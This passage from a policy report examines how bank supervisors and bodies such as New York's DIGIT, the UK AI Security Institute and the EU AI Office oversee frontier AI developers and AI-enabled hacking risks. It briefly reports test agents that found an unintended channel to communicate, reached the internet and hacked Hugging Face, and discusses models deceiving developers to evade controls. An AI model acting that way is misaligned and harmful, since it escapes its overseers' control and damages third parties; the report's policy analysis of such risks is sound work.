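| Between full examinations of some smaller US banks | 18 | 4.8 times | 14 times |

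At the faster rate, if a model could complete a one-hour hacking task at the time of one annual examination, its successors could complete a six-hour task by the next. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend, and the institute did not know whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump.

These figures don't directly measure the danger to a bank, because the tests use simulated networks and flaws that the testers planted, whereas a real bank has staff who watch for intruders. But the trend also leaves out price. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of hacking fell as fast, a $10,000 attack would cost less than $800 a year later, and many more criminals could afford it.

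### Fast warnings, few new rules, slow checks

Authorities were fastest at issuing warnings, which need no legal procedure or agreement on details. Bessent and Powell gave theirs in a private meeting, but such a meeting reaches few banks, and wider warnings took longer. The ESRB adopted its warning on June 25, more than two weeks after the general release of Fable 5, and published it twelve days later.

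Rules hardly changed. The US guidance of April 17 excluded generative and agentic AI, and the agencies could not have rewritten it in ten days. It concerned models that banks use, so it would not have protected them from attackers anyway. The ECB based its demand for plans on the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law that already required financial firms to manage risks to their computer systems. For this threat, the lack of new rules probably did little harm, because banks already had to keep their systems secure.

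The time needed for verification varied most. The UK institute could check the model within six days because it already had the tests, the staff and Anthropic's cooperation. Checking whether banks had become safer would take much longer. The ECB's supervisory teams would discuss each bank's plan after October 31 and monitor its progress, and the ECB would compare all the plans to find common problems. Evidence that banks had made the planned repairs would come later still.

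Supervisors had known about some of the weaknesses for roughly two years or more, much as they knew of Silicon Valley Bank's problems long before it failed. In the July letter, Buch reminded banks to fix problems that supervisors had found in earlier inspections and in a 2024 test of how well banks would recover from a cyberattack. A faster warning about Mythos could not make up for the delay in fixing them.

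Supervisors' checks also take up the time of the staff who fix banks' systems. The industry body AFME asked the ECB to delay inspections and simulated attacks and to cancel its annual questionnaire on computer risks, so that these specialists could work on the banks' defences. The ECB moved the questionnaire's deadline from September 2026 to February 2027 and agreed to consider other delays case by case. That was a reasonable compromise, but it meant the ECB would know less about banks' systems just when the threat was rising.

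*Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that US regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June, which was quicker than waiting for new guidance. But an examiner who asks a bank whether it can control its AI agents learns what the bank believes, and would need to see a test to know whether the bank is right.

### Whether broad principles can close the gap

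Rule-makers who act too early may miss the target or distort how the technology develops, but if they act too late, things can get out of control, Bailey said in remarks quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Broad principles combined with continuous supervision avoid much of this problem. The ECB could demand plans from banks without a law about Mythos, and it already had a team assigned to each bank. Its advice would also remain useful after Mythos, because a bank that patches quickly, limits what each user can reach and can restore its systems from backups is safer whichever model an attacker uses. Buch similarly called the change a long-term shift rather than a risk tied to any single tool.

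The episode supports this view on instructions to banks, but gives less support to the idea that principles are enough. Every authority told banks to patch faster. The banks that could run Mythos on their own systems found scores of specific weaknesses to repair, while the others had to guess which of their systems were most at risk. If supervisors call every new model a turning point, banks will eventually stop moving staff from other work in response, and a supervisor with no test results will struggle to say which warnings justify the move.

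The British government was considering going further, with standardised tests for the AI models that all UK banks use, after the Bank of England warned that voluntary monitoring was neither frequent nor systematic enough, according to Raconteur. Rodríguez Fernández wants independent national institutes to test any frontier model before its developer offers it to banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. Both proposals would help supervisors judge the models banks use, but would do less against outside attackers, who can choose models never offered to banks. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent together with Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks, Anand and colleagues report.

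To protect banks from outsiders, a testing body would therefore have to cover the models attackers can get, including those anyone can download, and quickly pass the results to supervisors, who could turn them into a standard for banks. An examiner doesn't need to know anything about AI to find out that a bank takes 30 days to install a critical patch. But the examiner can't tell the bank how much faster it needs to be until somebody measures how fast current models can turn that patch into an attack.

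## Who should supervise the developers of frontier models?

Bank supervisors depend on others to oversee the companies that train frontier models. In New York, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives part of that job to the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the department's authority now covers large AI developers even when they have nothing to do with finance.

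### New York's office for frontier developers

According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and a heavily amended final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office within the department, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), will administer the act.

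The act covers any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Companies that only use such a model or build products on it are exempt (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). For the bank's lending agent, the act would apply to the model's developer but not to the vendor or the bank.

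Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report on each new model, but it can appear on the day of the model's release, which is too late for a supervisor to prepare. Every three months, they must send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models in-house. This may be the most valuable of the three duties because it covers models the public has not seen.

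Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to DIGIT within 72 hours. California's similar law allows 15 days, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But the definition of an incident is narrow. Under the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. The other two kinds of incident are harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

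It is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report the best-known incident of 2026. In July, the company was testing the hacking skills of a group of agents, most of them running on an unreleased model. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how the agents found an unintended way to communicate, got onto the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died, but the deception clause might have applied. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued, though, that the agents deceived no one, or that the test was meant to bring out such behaviour.

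### What the office can and cannot do

Large developers pay DIGIT's operating costs in proportionate shares, much as banks fund many of their supervisors. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, neither earlier versions of the bill nor California's law included this arrangement. It allows the office to grow without competing for tax money, but the act doesn't specify how to calculate each company's share.

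A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has paid its share and filed a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence. The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the act does not let DIGIT refuse a company because its models are dangerous. The office also cannot approve or reject a model, test one, inspect a developer's premises or delay a release. The department's bank examiners can enter a bank and ask for its files, but the act does not give the department that power over AI companies.

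The penalties are small for companies of this size. DIGIT can charge $1,000 for each day that a disclosure statement is missing or false. A full year of these fines would total $365,000, about 0.07% of the revenue of the smallest company that could be fined. For more serious violations, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The original act allowed ten times as much. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer that promises less in its framework is less exposed to lawsuits.

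DIGIT could become much stronger because it has the power to write rules to carry out the act and to require more reporting, for example on what a developer learned from an incident. California gave its agency no such broad authority. New York's financial regulator has written and enforced cybersecurity rules for almost a decade, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects it may seek a similar lead on AI.

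The office was still very small in autumn 2026. On September 21, about three months before the act was due to take effect, Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee. Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, joined as deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10. A week later the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate enforcement unit, which was also still hiring. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) says the unit will enforce the law, investigate harms and help develop policy.

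A compliance lawyer is a sensible first hire for an office that mostly receives documents. But somebody will also have to read a developer's summary of the risk that its unreleased model could escape its controls, and judge whether the reasoning is sound. DIGIT may be able to get help from the state's universities. SUNY, the state university system, is setting up a centre at Binghamton for technical research into the safety and security of AI models.

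In late October two New York legislators introduced a second bill that would go further, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. State-licensed examiners would assess developers' safety practices, and the attorney general could ask a court to halt the use of a model in New York. The bill would also cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they have sold nothing yet.

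The federal government may try to stop states from supervising AI developers. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the White House's *National Policy Framework* asks Congress to override state laws that regulate AI development. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. It is odd for one state office to supervise developers on behalf of the whole country, but the office can share reports with other public bodies at its discretion. Narayan suggests that states could share them over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A bank supervisor in Ohio might then learn of a dangerous incident within days.

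### Reaching developers through the banks' suppliers

Financial supervisors elsewhere can reach the developers less directly, through their powers over companies that supply banks. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if disruption to its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority then oversee the supplier together. The Treasury usually designates suppliers on their recommendation, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*, but it can do so without one.

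The UK's rules for critical third parties took effect in January 2025, but they apply only to designated companies, so they bound nobody for 18 months (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, 2026). In July 2026 the Treasury designated parts of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It had found that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on these four cloud providers (Stanciuc, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*, 2026). In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

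Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine firms the Treasury designated. Google trains frontier models, but only its Google Cloud EMEA business is designated, and the regulators oversee only the services on which the financial system depends. Banks do get frontier models through the big cloud companies. If the regulators treated such a hosted model as a critical service, they could ask how the cloud company handles updates to it and what happens when it goes down. They would still look mainly at resilience. They would be very concerned about an outage that stopped every bank's lending agent, but the regime is poorly suited to dealing with an agent that keeps running and misreads pay stubs.

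The case for designating a frontier developer is getting stronger as banks come to depend on outside AI. Wraight (2026) reports that a Bank of England and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms, though not all of that AI comes from frontier developers. Designation would probably get the developer to listen to supervisors and give them regular information about its service to banks, but it would give them no say over whether the developer trains a more dangerous model.

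The European Union has a similar regime under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, and Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system* describes the British regime as the UK version of it. The EU designated 19 suppliers in November 2025. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names cloud companies, IBM, Bloomberg and the telecoms company Orange among them. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the EU's list either. EU overseers can inspect a supplier and make recommendations. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can as a last resort make banks stop using the service, which might hurt the banks more than the supplier. In January 2026 British and EU authorities agreed to cooperate on overseeing such companies, according to Insurance Journal's *UK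 Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

US bank regulators have an older power that does not require designation. Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, they can examine certain services a company performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself. If a bank buys a lending agent directly from a frontier developer, the law could plausibly apply to the developer's work for that bank. It would not obviously apply to training or to the developer's other customers. No US bank regulator appears to have announced an examination of a frontier developer. Suppliers may also resist. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that when Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia, the company let them read some documents on its laptops but not take anything away.

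### Leaving it to the sector regulators

The White House thinks that existing regulators are enough, with the security agencies handling frontier models' national security risks. The best argument for this view is that a model's danger depends on what people do with it, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from an attempt to steal a password. The difference lies in who sends the email and to whom, which someone who observes its use can see.

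By this reasoning, the bank supervisor should oversee the lending agent. An AI authority that tested the underlying model would learn almost nothing about part-time workers' pay stubs. Sector regulators can also set different limits for the same model in banks and hospitals. A bank, for example, might be allowed to let it draft letters but not release money. If one regulator makes a mistake, it stays within one industry.

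This works well for risks that arise when a regulated firm uses a model, but badly when no such firm is involved. A terrorist who asks for help with a pathogen belongs to no sector, and neither do a developer's own agents, which broke into Hugging Face before the model went on sale. The security agencies could cover some of these risks, but a bank supervisor would then depend on agencies that work in secret and have no duty to tell it anything. The Mythos episode showed how much supervisors' advice suffers when they have no test results.

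### One body for every sector

The case for a central body rests partly on a shortage of experts. Suppose a country can recruit 60 people who know how to test frontier models. If it divides them among twelve regulators, each gets five, too few to cover hacking, biology and loss of control. Developers would also have to answer the same questions twelve times. One team of 60 could test each model once and send the results to all twelve regulators.

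A second argument concerns shared failures. Imagine that twenty banks each use a different model for lending, and that each model has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least five banks are in trouble in the same year is

P = Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(20 − *k*), for *k* from 5 to 20

which comes to about 1 in 730,000. Now suppose that all twenty banks use the same model. The average number of banks in trouble is still one every five years, but there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that all twenty fail together. An examiner who visits one bank sees a 1% risk in both cases. The danger is visible only to someone who knows what the other banks use, and the same model may also be at work in hospitals and tax offices, where no bank supervisor looks. Real banks fall somewhere between these extremes, although the Cambridge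 survey's finding that 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models puts them uncomfortably close to the second.

Wills adds that a supervisor inside the developers would know about new abilities before the public did, and could arrange for critical institutions to get time to adapt before a release. Banks had nine weeks between the announcement of Mythos and the release of a similar model because Anthropic chose to wait.

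Britain and the United States have both built the testing part of a supervisor for frontier developers. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, researches the risks of advanced AI, tests models and informs the government, but it has no power over developers. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its annual budget is over six times the £10 million the government announced in 2024 to improve AI skills across all the main regulators.

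The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing. It works through voluntary agreements with developers, concentrates on risks such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and evaluates foreign models. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024. CAISI does not appear to publish a headcount, but if each employee cost $300,000 in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover about 33 people, with nothing left for computing.

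Three proposals before Congress would add the missing powers. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by December 4, 2026, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how far they go:

| Proposal | Distinctive features |
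|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised version) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies; developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties; the government may limit how fast capabilities grow |

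The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision, since its evaluators would resemble the OCC examiners stationed at JPMorgan. But JPMorgan's case also shows that examiners stationed inside a company may not question what it does. Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would give the regulator the most leverage at the right moment, but the regulator would have to work quickly because developers release several models a year. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would grow about 14-fold if the faster of the UK institute's two estimates holds.

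A specialised regulator could have the same weaknesses as OFHEO, which supervised only two powerful companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and relied on Congress for its money. A frontier AI regulator might supervise half a dozen companies with at least as much money and influence. The OCC can risk displeasing one bank because it supervises many others and is funded by their fees, but a regulator with six companies needs each of them to cooperate. New York's charges on developers would protect a regulator's budget from legislators, but not its powers, and a government can easily redirect such a body, as it did when it gave CAISI a new name and instructions. A central supervisor would also hold secrets from every leading developer. Wills warns that this would make it a target for hackers, and that its remit might spread to lesser risks until it neglects the worst ones.

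### Dividing the work, as the EU does

The EU's AI Act tries to get the benefits of both by overseeing models separately from their uses. The national authority that already supervises a bank usually oversees the bank's uses of AI too. The act treats assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance as high-risk uses. A bank's agent that recommends whether to grant a mortgage would almost certainly count as high-risk, but one that only copies figures from a pay stub might not, because the act has exceptions for narrow preparatory tasks.

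The national financial supervisor would check that the bank complies with the high-risk rules, such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these rules to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The Commission's AI Office oversees the developers. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and give product makers the information they need. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations, must also test for such risks, reduce them, secure the model and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines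 of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not approve models before release.

| Body | How it gets information | Does it test models? | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT, New York | Developers must report | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Developers cooperate voluntarily | Yes | No |
| CAISI, United States | Mainly voluntary agreements | Yes | No |
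| AI Office, EU | Developers must report, and it can demand more | It has the power to | Yes, within the EU |

The EU's division of supervision between national authorities and the AI Office suits the abilities of each. Bank examiners and the AI Office don't need each other's expertise, such as knowing what a sound mortgage looks like or how to test whether a model would help someone make nerve agents. If a national authority cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply any information it considers relevant within 30 days.

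Some faults are not clearly the responsibility of either the financial supervisor or the AI Office. One example is the new model version that understates the income of applicants with several part-time jobs. The financial supervisor has no authority over the developer. The AI Office does, but its strongest duties concern systemic risks such as weapons, large-scale hacking and loss of control, not misread pay stubs. The developer may not have broken any rule. The vendor seldom becomes responsible for the model either, because under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original.

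Thousands of applicants could therefore be wrongly refused even if both authorities do their jobs properly. Commercial pressure will often solve the problem, because a developer wants to keep its banking customers. When it does not, somebody has to notice that supervisors in several countries are seeing the same fault and raise it with the developer. The AI Office could do this if national supervisors routinely reported such faults to it, but that again depends on 27 countries, most of which were late in naming a contact point. The 30-day wait for information is also long for a model that may no longer be in use in six months.

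### Licensed private examiners

Others would leave most of the testing to private companies. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose one version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them, and each developer has to hire one. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checks their results and can withdraw a licence. Anthropic would be one of the developers hiring a regulator, so it is fair to ask whether the plan is too lenient on developers.

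The main attraction of private examiners is that they could pay staff much more than the state can. They could also change their methods without waiting for new legislation. New York's second bill adopts part of this approach by using state-licensed examiners. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that independent experts need the same technical background as company researchers, or the companies can "run circles around them". He said that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only limited access to company information and a few days for their review. An examiner with a legal mandate could insist on more access and time. The first RAISE bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors, but legislators removed this requirement before passing it.

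Aviation shows how delegated checking can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design is safe, and it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, who stayed on the company's payroll and were overseen by an FAA office of a few dozen.

Boeing gave its 737 MAX new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on the reading of a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and 346 people died.

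Boeing's early safety assessment said that MCAS could move the tail surface by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests, Boeing raised this limit to 2.5 degrees, and important FAA officials did not learn of the change. By then the FAA had handed much of the system's review back to Boeing. A House committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known of serious problems and not passed them on. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that gave the FAA more say over which employees represent it and barred companies from interfering with them.

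A licensed examiner of AI models would work for a separate company, unlike Boeing's staff, whose boss wanted the aircraft delivered on time. But the developer hiring the examiner would still want its model released on time, and could hire a different examiner next year. Boeing's other failure would carry over almost unchanged. Its software became more powerful after the people responsible for judging it had formed their view, which is a constant risk with models that developers update every few months. An examiner's certificate would therefore have to apply to one version with stated settings and permissions, and lapse when they change.

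There is good evidence that a better contract can make private auditors more honest. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes an experiment on a random group of these factories. The regulator assigned their auditors at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory whose reading was in fact over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

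A frontier AI regulator could copy most of this. It could pick each developer's examiner, pay the examiners from a fund to which all developers contribute, which is how New York already pays for DIGIT, and repeat some of the tests. Random assignment would help less with six developers and perhaps three competent examiners, because they would all soon know one another well. Repeating the tests would also be harder than repeating a pollution reading, which takes a technician and an instrument. To retest whether a model can take over a company's network, the regulator would need a team like the UK institute's and access to the same version of the model. Private examiners could greatly reduce the number of such people the government needs, but if it employed none, it would be in the FAA's position and would have to take the examiners' word for their results.
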